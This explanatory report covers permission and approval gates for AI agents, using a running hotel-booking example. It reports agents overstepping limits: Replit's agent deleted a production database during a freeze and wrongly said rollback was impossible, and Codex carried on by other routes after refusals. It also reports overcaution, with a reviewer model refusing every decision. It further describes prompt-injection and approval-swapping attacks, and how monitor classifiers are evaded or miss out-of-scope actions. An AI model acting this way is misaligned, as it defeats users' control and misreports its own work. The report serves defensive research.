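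The first group approved or denied each action. For the second group, a model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and leaving the other ten for the participant to decide. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked | Prompts per person | Total time |
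|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | About 60% | 40% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automated review | About 54% | 46% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Rules written by the user | About 40% | 67% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants in its group, so people made those decisions too, and the middle row doesn't show what automated review blocks by itself. After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

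The rules were weak mainly because most of them left participants to decide about each action later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, they were prompted about 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Only 15 overreach actions went through automatically under "allow". Even for private information, where "never" would have stopped two overreach actions without blocking anything useful, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

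Yan's study doesn't explain why people approved more of what they had asked to see. Selection may account for part of the gap in approvals, because the strictest participants chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But those automatic refusals count as blocked, and the group that wrote rules still blocked the least overall. Perhaps people who have just written rules assume that any request they see has already passed some check. The group that wrote rules reported no less control than the other groups did.

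Several things limit the result. Yan added participants to the third group after the random assignment had ended, although the pattern was similar without them. No real money or messages were at stake. Some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance, which counts as overreach because nobody had requested it, so approving it was not obviously a mistake. Reading someone's private messages to help with a trip is harder to defend, and 17 of the 23 people who had "ask" for private information and saw that prompt approved it.

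Rules should require approval for only a narrow range of actions. The hotel permission requires it only for totals between $400 and $450 and refuses anything higher, so it settles most cases in advance. A rule such as "ask before spending money" would prompt the user about every purchase. Yan suggests showing users which actions would trigger prompts before they choose a rule. The software could also detect repeated approvals and offer a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as one for messages to one person. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. The user should therefore confirm such a rule separately, preferably not in the middle of a task. For actions the user can reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, instead of a prompt that waits for an answer.

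### What developers say they do

Of the 107 developers who answered the questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another described almost giving up on review with three hours left before a deadline. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

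Over three-quarters of the same people reported checking writes, deletions and requests for higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said this of unexpected requests. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access, but 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. It makes sense to record absolute refusals like this as deny rules, because the user has already decided and a prompt would only give her the chance to approve the request by mistake.

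Developers who review an agent's code carefully often don't review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant. A harmful action may leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent can run a command that exposes a password and still produce a good program, and a developer who checks every line will find nothing wrong.

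Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Warnings and training alone therefore look like a weak remedy, though a survey at one point in time can't establish cause and effect.

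Wu and colleagues did find closer scrutiny among developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in the code. These developers less often approved four risky types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Developers who inspect diffs may also just be more careful people. Still, the finding agrees with the Ledger study, where the largest gains came from showing reviewers the evidence.

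### Approving a plan

Users pay more attention when an agent proposes a plan than when it asks permission for a single action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher figure shows that users read plans and push back, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since they often reject a plan only because they would have done the task differently.

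Asking users to approve a plan also addresses what developers worry about. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt their agents, 65% chose a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, and 51% chose changes beyond the request. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. A prompt to approve a single command usually doesn't reveal a misunderstanding, and it comes too late to correct one.

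For the hotel, the assistant might propose to find three quiet rooms for the nights of 12 and 13 March, each at most $400 for the whole stay, and to book the one with the best reviews. If the user meant $400 a night, she can say so before the search begins. She can also ask to see the shortlist before the assistant books. But the plan doesn't specify which room the assistant will find, and a planted review may later change its choice. The gate still has to check the final call against her limits and ensure that what runs is what she approved.

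### What a refusal covers

After a refusal, an agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. Often the user wants that, for example when she turns down a room at Quay House and hopes for a cheaper one. But Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the user couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend offering separate answers for "not this action" and "not this approach at all".

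MCP's elicitation distinguishes declining a request from dismissing it. A user who closes the window hasn't refused the booking, so the site may ask her again later. She hasn't approved it either, and the host should treat no response the same way. If she is asleep when the $430 request arrives, the booking has to wait, even if the room sells out.

The host should also turn a broad refusal into a rule. When the user presses "Stay under $400", the software can remove bookings between $400 and $450 from her permission, and the gate will then refuse them without asking her. If the host only passes her answer to the model as text, the assistant may propose a $440 room an hour later.

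## Letting a model review actions in the user's place

A host can avoid that wait by having a second model answer approval requests while the user is asleep. Several coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Kiro, now offer this kind of review. Most of the evidence about it therefore comes from programming, where a bad action can delete a branch or leak a password. That evidence applies only loosely to tasks such as booking a hotel.

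### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which the software handles a proposed action, stopping at the first step that applies:

1. The software checks the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. In auto mode it ignores allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
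2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working directory without review, with exceptions such as a list of protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, a separate model that is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. This covers most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule, and can look for a safer way to do the job.

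Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the agent's actions in two stages. In the first, it outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding, and the second decision is final. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation because the job might belong to someone else.

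The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups). The software removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, which could contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tried leaving both in, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

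A reviewer built this way could stop the $430 booking at Quay House, since it would have both "at most $400" and `total_usd=430`. But it would have no price for `checkout(basket_id="bsk_7f3e")`. Claude Code lets developers attach a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read, so a host could supply the basket's total without passing on the guest reviews. The agent still reads the reviews, so a separate probe scans incoming tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

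What the user says in the conversation can tighten or loosen the review. If she says "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until she lifts the restriction. But it rereads the conversation each time, so compaction can remove the restriction, as it did in Summer Yue's inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold. An approval has to be specific, so "You can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. Some blocks hold even if the user approves the action in the conversation. To send private code or secrets to an outside destination, for example, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

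If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software pauses auto mode and asks the user. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues the rest of its work. If the classifier returns no usable answer, the software refuses the action.

Auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and reached all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan. Scripted runs and sessions under Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, where the user approves most actions. A project's settings file can't turn on auto mode, so a downloaded project can't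 switch a user's approvals to the classifier.

### Codex and Kiro

Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that a program can reach. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when the agent asks to go beyond the sandbox, a second Codex agent can decide instead of the user. This reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up more information. If the agent were booking on a travel site, the reviewer's information would probably include the price of the basket, but it might also include text that somebody had planted in a guest review.

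After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to use a workaround to get the same outcome. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

Automated review removes most interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 720 needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

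Kiro's reviewer, which Giri and Raina introduced on 10 November, can also return "unsure", and Kiro then prompts the user. In a week of use inside Amazon, permission rules decided about 70% of actions. Of the rest, Kiro handled roughly 97% without prompting the user, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. These figures measure interruptions, not how many decisions were right. But the third answer suits a case like the $430 room, where only the user knows whether $30 matters.

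| | Claude Code | Codex | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those no rule settles, except most reads and project edits | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Those no rule settles |
| Possible answers | Allow or block | Approve or deny | Approve, block or ask the user |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Asks the user after 3 steps in a row |
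| Default | On for interactive sessions | Off | Off, and for paid users only |

### The companies' own error rates

A reviewer can block a harmless action (a false alarm) or let a harmful one through (a miss). Anthropic first published rates for both errors when the classifier ran on an older model, Sonnet 4.6.

The classifier raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

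The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage, which may make the result look better than it would on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier accepted this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

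In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, its reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers only running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer rated most of those missed actions too minor to block, and that the researchers often agreed. A miss rate therefore depends partly on how much harm the tester thinks is worth stopping.

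To measure false alarms, OpenAI checked how often the reviewer approved requests that users had approved, and found that it did so 99.1% of the time. Users approve nearly everything, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to data use. The model graded each session for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

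This shows that serious harm still happens when people approve actions by hand, but it is weaker evidence that auto mode prevents more of it. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode before it was the default may have had different habits or less delicate work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged auto-mode sessions more often for harmless reasons, the share of them with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented no more harm.

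### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic had two outside organisations attack auto mode before making it the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety group, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of all the attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

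That total includes the attacks Anthropic had studied. Apollo had withheld other attacks from Anthropic, and on these the stronger classifier caught about half of those previously missed and missed about 2% of those previously caught. If the miss rate on the withheld attacks also started near 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kind. The exercise can't measure the miss rate for ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

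Trajectory Labs tested Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode against 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. It ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with approval checks switched off.

The same test is more informative about Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and that version might have done better.

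Ten runs of one scenario are also less informative than ten different scenarios. If the 72 scenarios are a fair sample, seeing no successful attacks is still compatible with attacks working in about 4% of similar scenarios. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and *BrowseSafe++* found that an attacker who can revise the text often does much better. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that succeeded in most of a handful of runs against Opus 5 in auto mode.

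### Why an independent test found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, with a far worse result. The test used 128 requests for jobs such as cleaning up old files, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk were not. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the permitted scope (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

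Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never received. The agent made 36.8% of the changes by editing files in the project, which auto mode allowed without review. Auto mode still exempts most project edits because, according to Anthropic, users can inspect them later through version control. But when the expected command-line tool was missing, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state, with much the same effect as running the command. The miss rate for cleaning up files was 92.9%.

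On the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the permitted ones. Much of the difference from Anthropic's figures is due to the kind of task. Employees' everyday tool calls are mostly routine, whereas Ji and colleagues chose requests that were hard to interpret. They say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict the 17%.

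The two tests also define a miss differently. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that a person had objected to. In the independent test, an action was out of scope if it touched anything outside the benchmark's answer key. Suppose a user had asked only for "a hotel room" and a tester had privately set a $400 limit. A $900 booking would count as a miss, although neither the assistant nor the reviewer could have known the limit.

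In a November follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three tools' reviewers let through 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the out-of-scope actions they received. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed it to delete only her own files.

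Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rates are based on only 24 actions. Its reviewer was also inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of them in three passes with the original requests.

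Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because Opus 5.5 refused every request for a second-stage decision and the software treats a refusal as a block. The same behavior raised false alarms from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with a sentence stating the scope, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. Those sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas real users will leave things out. Still, a host will probably gain more by asking the user for her price limit before the search begins than by using a better reviewer.

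A clear limit doesn't help a reviewer that can't tell what an action affects. In a common set-up with several models, Yang and colleagues tested commands that cancelled a job by its number, without showing whose job it was. Even with the scope stated, the reviewers missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, and adding tool results reduced that to 4%. Anthropic's decision to withhold those results makes such misses more likely, and the same problem would arise with the travel site's basket number.

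Codex's reviewer receives tool results but made a different mistake. It rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorization and medium on risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A reviewer that works this way might let the assistant make an unwanted booking because the site offers free cancellation.

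Reviewers can also miss harm when a command is exactly what the user requested. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such commands that auto mode allowed. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also dropped three tables. The paper's system, CAPER, blocked both. It runs a command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of the effects. A host can't rehearse a booking on the travel site this way unless the site's operator provides a test version.

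### Review that users can't see or switch off

Claude Code and Kiro tell users when a model is reviewing actions. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 (the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex) and found that agents don't always tell users this.

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it once created an e-mail draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as needing no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request, though a model's account of its own software is weak evidence. The researchers concluded that the chatbot sometimes used automated review without telling the user. The user could turn this off only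 by removing the agent's access to the tool.

Codex was more open about model review, with a visible setting that was off by default. But the setting applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't have a model review web requests while she reviewed deletions herself. ChatGPT's chat mode instead asked the user about every action that had a permission attached, and she couldn't approve any in advance.

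ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail there without asking, although the chat mode needed permission to do the same. In the hotel booking, a user's permission choices in one mode may therefore not protect her in another.

Michael and Roesner could observe these closed products only from the outside, and companies change them often. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so the chatbot may behave differently now. The finding matters for other products too, because a user who believes she will be asked for approval has no reason to set a stricter rule.

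### Whether to give the decision to a model

The best argument for automated review is that people review actions badly. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, auto mode blocked far more of them than the paid testers did, and its performance didn't decline over a long session. Many users had also turned approvals off, and any competent reviewer is an improvement for them. Trębacz and colleagues add that the working agent is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle to finishing the task. A separate reviewer only decides whether to approve actions, and engineers can test it on that alone.

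Michael and Roesner prefer to have ordinary code enforce permissions wherever possible, because it gives the same answer every time and planted text can't override it. Claude Code's verdicts on the same 24 actions varied, which supports their view. But code can only apply limits that somebody has written down, and the follow-up study suggests that models also judge poorly when those limits are missing. Both have the most trouble when the user has a preference she hasn't mentioned, which she can supply on the spot if she reads the approval request carefully.

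The companies don't present their reviewers as a full replacement for people or fixed rules. OpenAI says its red teams misled auto-review into approving commands, and that auto-review doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for a user who already checks every action carefully.

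Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving car company, combine all three methods. They deny the most dangerous commands in their settings and let auto mode review most of the rest. One engineer switches back to manual approval when Claude Code reviews colleagues' code for him, and reads each review before it goes out. The hotel assistant could work similarly. Fixed rules would refuse any room above $450, and the user would decide on those between $400 and $450. A model could review harmless extras that no rule mentions, such as a message telling the hotel she will arrive late.

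## Enforcing the decision when the action happens

A gate has to apply the decision on a hotel booking to the request that reaches the travel site, no matter who made the decision. This can fail if the agent can reach the site without going through the gate, or if the price changes after the approval.

### Where a gate can stand

Security engineers call it complete mediation when every action in a system passes through a check. Putting the check in one place rarely achieves this for an agent, because each place covers only some of the routes through which the agent can act.

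| Position | What the gate can check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | The user's request and each tool call | Requests from programs that the agent starts |
| Proxy between agent and tools | The name and arguments of each typed call | Clicks, shell commands and direct requests to the site |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network addresses | A wrong booking on a site the agent may contact |
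| Browser | The page and the web requests it sends | Anything the agent does outside the browser |
| Operator's server | Every request to the site, and the true price | A booking that breaks a limit only the host knows |

A gate in the agent's own software has the most context but is also the easiest for the agent to interfere with. An agent that can run programs on the same machine may be able to edit the gate's settings or answer the approval request itself.

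The gate may also block one tool but leave another that does the same job. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 configurations of three coding agents using a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace. OpenCode's Plan mode removes the main agent's file editor but not its command line. The agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary Build mode, all without involving the user. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line too, and only 76 outcomes remained possible.

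A proxy on another machine is harder to tamper with, but it receives only the calls that the agent sends through it. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture for programmers, gives the example of a program that sends grades straight to Canvas, a course-management system. Rules about tool calls don't apply to that request. The operating system can block the connection to Canvas but can't check whether a grade is correct.

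A builder can close many of these gaps by keeping the credential from the agent. If only the proxy holds the token for the travel site, the site will refuse any request that the agent sends directly. This doesn't work for an agent in the user's logged-in browser, because the browser already has access to her account.

### A gate in the browser

ceLLMate, the system mentioned earlier that checks web requests instead of clicks, is a Chrome extension. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, found that restricting an agent's individual actions was easy to get around. When they barred an agent from navigating to the site Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. But however the agent reaches a checkout page, the browser normally has to send a request to the shop's server to place an order, and the extension can stop that request.

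The extension first has to know which request places an order. Meng and colleagues propose that each site publish an agent sitemap, a list of its security-relevant requests and what each one does. In their example for Amazon, a request to a certain checkout address means `PlaceOrder`, and the entry also gives the location of the total on the checkout page. The site or a trusted third party supplies ready-made policies, such as a purchase cap with the amount left blank. If the user tells the agent to check out only if the total is under $50, a model selects the purchase cap and fills in 50. The model receives only the user's instruction and the policy descriptions, so a planted review can't influence it. The user then confirms the completed policy, which stays fixed until she changes it.

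A cap on each order would still let the agent buy two $49 carts, so the extension can also count orders and block any after the first. Another problem is that the page may still show the old total if the agent checks out immediately after changing a quantity. Meng and colleagues slow the agent down with a small proxy, but they consider this a stopgap. A site can fix the problem properly by disabling its checkout button until the total is correct, as Amazon does.

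To test the extension, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, for example by trying to delete a project. The active policy allowed only reading and writing issues. The extension blocked all 12 attacks, but each one required an action that the policy forbade. The extension wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from posting something harmful in a comment, because the policy allowed comments. It added 7.25% to 15% to page-loading time.

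The extension doesn't check WebSockets, the open connections that many sites use for live updates. Another extension could also interfere with this one. If a sitemap omits an action, the user is no better protected against it than she is now. For the hotel, someone would have to maintain a sitemap of the travel site, and the extension would read the price from the page, which the operator writes.

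### Tying an approval to one request

Approval of one action can authorize another. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) showed this with MCP's elicitation requests. Its test server used exactly the same message to request approval for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. Both payments went through after the client answered "accept".

The remedy is to attach the approval to a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. If the data changes, so does the digest. Suppose the user has asked to confirm the final choice, and the assistant has found a room at Harbour Inn for $380. The gate would then proceed as follows.

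1. **Prepare the exact request.** The gate gets the current price and terms from the site without booking anything, and stores the full request:

```
{"action": "book_room",
 "hotel": "Harbour Inn",
 "check_in": "2027-03-12",
 "check_out": "2027-03-14",
 "total_cents": 38000,
 "currency": "USD",
 "payee": "travel site",
 "card": "ending 4471",
 "free_cancellation_until": "2027-03-05",
 "reference": "asst-7c19"}
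```

2. **Compute the digest.** The gate puts the request r into a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and a fixed way of writing numbers, and computes h = SHA-256(standard form of r).
3. **Obtain approval for that digest.** The gate builds the approval screen from the stored request. With the user's answer, it saves h, her identity, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random value that works only once. UT Austin's example expires after 15 minutes.
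4. **Recheck the state.** Just before booking, the gate asks the site again for the price, terms and availability. It also checks that the digest still matches, that the approval hasn't expired and that nobody has used the nonce.
5. **Execute once.** The gate marks the nonce as used and sends the stored request, not a new version from the agent.
6. **Record the result.** The gate looks up the booking on the site and saves its number, total and terms in a receipt alongside the approval.

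Some booking services already separate preparing a booking from making it. Partners following Booking.com's developer guide, *Create orders*, first request a preview with the price and conditions, then save the order token that comes with it for the booking request.

Small formatting differences can break the match. Kodathala and colleagues examined a Microsoft toolkit that ties approvals to digests and found that three of five sample decimal numbers would produce a different digest in a checker written in another programming language. The mismatch would only block valid actions, and writing amounts in whole cents avoids it.

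In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, an agent asked permission to e-mail a report to the user's boss and secretly added a blind copy to an attacker. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the agent's description, but all 15 refused when the screen was built from the stored request and showed the actual recipients. The researchers didn't test human approvers.

Many developer tools lack this link between approval and action. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test for it in eight approval mechanisms from agent frameworks. Three resisted changes to the arguments after approval, one resisted them partly, and four failed. LangGraph and Agno, for example, ran whatever arguments were in the saved state when the agent resumed. In five of the frameworks' mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state let the same action run twice on one approval. These results are for the tools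 as supplied, and a careful team can add some of the missing checks.

Kodathala and colleagues also built a gateway, ASU, that follows much the same sequence and has the user sign the digest on her phone. In their scripted tests, ASU stopped every attempt to swap the action, reuse the approval or exceed a standing grant, while approvals without a digest allowed all of them. Using the phone added no measurable protection over a trusted screen on the agent's machine, though it would help if an attacker controlled that machine.

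### When $380 becomes $430

Suppose the user approves the room at $380, and the site raises the price to $430 before payment. The recheck detects the difference, so the gate must not send the order. Her standing permission requires her approval for a total of $430, so the gate sends her a new request with a new digest. The agent can't use the old approval for the $430 booking, because the digests differ. If the price had risen to $460, the gate would refuse the booking.

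A drop to $370 also changes the digest, but few users would want another prompt for that. The user could instead approve "this room, up to $380", which fixes everything except the price. ASU's standing grants allow such bounds.

The price can still change between the recheck and the charge, and the host can't prevent this alone. The order has to carry the approved total, or a token for that exact quote, and the site has to refuse to charge any other price. European payment rules require a similar check for online payments. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code authenticating a payment must be tied to the amount and payee, and that changing either makes the code invalid.

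A browser can also compare the outgoing request with what the user approved. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a page that shows a harmless payee, waits for the user to approve, and replaces the payee as the form leaves the browser. The paper's modified browser compares the recipient and amount at that moment. If either has changed, it cancels the action and asks the user again. In tests on 24 scenarios with a simulated user, the complete system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from at least 68% to zero, and the agents finished 78% of legitimate tasks. The final comparison doesn't cover every field, so a page that kept the price but changed the dates could pass it.

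A digest is also of little use if the request only points to something that can change. The call `checkout(basket_id="bsk_7f3e")` has the same digest whether the basket costs $380 or $430, so the gate has to fingerprint the basket's contents too. Programmers face the same problem when an approved file stays the same but something it depends on changes. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites a design that ties approval of an agent's skill to all of the skill's dependencies and works them out again when the skill runs.

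### Lost replies, failed checks and missing answers

If the connection drops after the gate sends the order, the room may have been booked without the gate receiving confirmation. In *Common error responses*, Expedia Group tells partners to use a unique reference for every booking request. In its car-rental documentation, it warns that a booking may be confirmed and charged even when no reply arrives, and tells partners to look up the booking by that reference.

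The gate should do the same before it tries again. If it finds the booking, it writes the receipt. If it doesn't, it can resend the stored request with the same reference, provided the site rejects duplicates. If the site doesn't reject them, the gate shouldn't retry, because the first order might still be in progress. The gate must also mark the approval as used before it sends the order. If it waited for confirmation and crashed before marking the approval, the approval would still be valid and could be used to pay for another room.

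When a check fails, UT Austin recommends that the software stop and return the reason, the state it observed and a proposed new request that it hasn't run. For the hotel, the user would learn that the price had risen from $380 to $430 and could approve the new total without searching again.

If nobody answers an approval request, it should expire. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises builders to set a time limit, pass the request to a second reviewer if there is one, and otherwise default to a safe action, usually blocking the agent's action. UT Austin allows an emergency override but requires a stronger identity check, fuller logging and a review afterwards.

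Blocking an action can cause harm if the agent is partway through a task. If the assistant cancels the user's old hotel booking and then waits for approval of the new one, she may end up with no room. It should book the new room first, preferably with free cancellation, and then cancel the old one.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

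The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent's credentials still worked on the live database, and SaaStr says it had never expected the preview and live versions to share a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion "unacceptable".

Masad then announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better recovery and a planning-only mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published application uses the production one. The same destructive command would now erase test data, even if the model ignored the instruction.

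A temporary freeze can work similarly. The owner can withdraw the agent's write access, or set a switch that the gate checks before every change. The switch has to cover every route to the data, since an agent that can't use the database tool may still be able to change the data from a command line.

The incident also shows why the gate, not the agent, has to write the receipt. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account. Its explanation that it had "panicked" deserves the same caution. In the hotel example, the booking number and total on the travel site are better evidence than the assistant's "All booked!" message.

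### Standing grants that outlive their purpose

An approval for one booking expires within minutes, but an "Always allow" grant may last for months. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that a stored credential can keep working long after the user meant it to expire. Its review of 435 works found more about how agents accumulate and retrieve information than about how to control or withdraw it.

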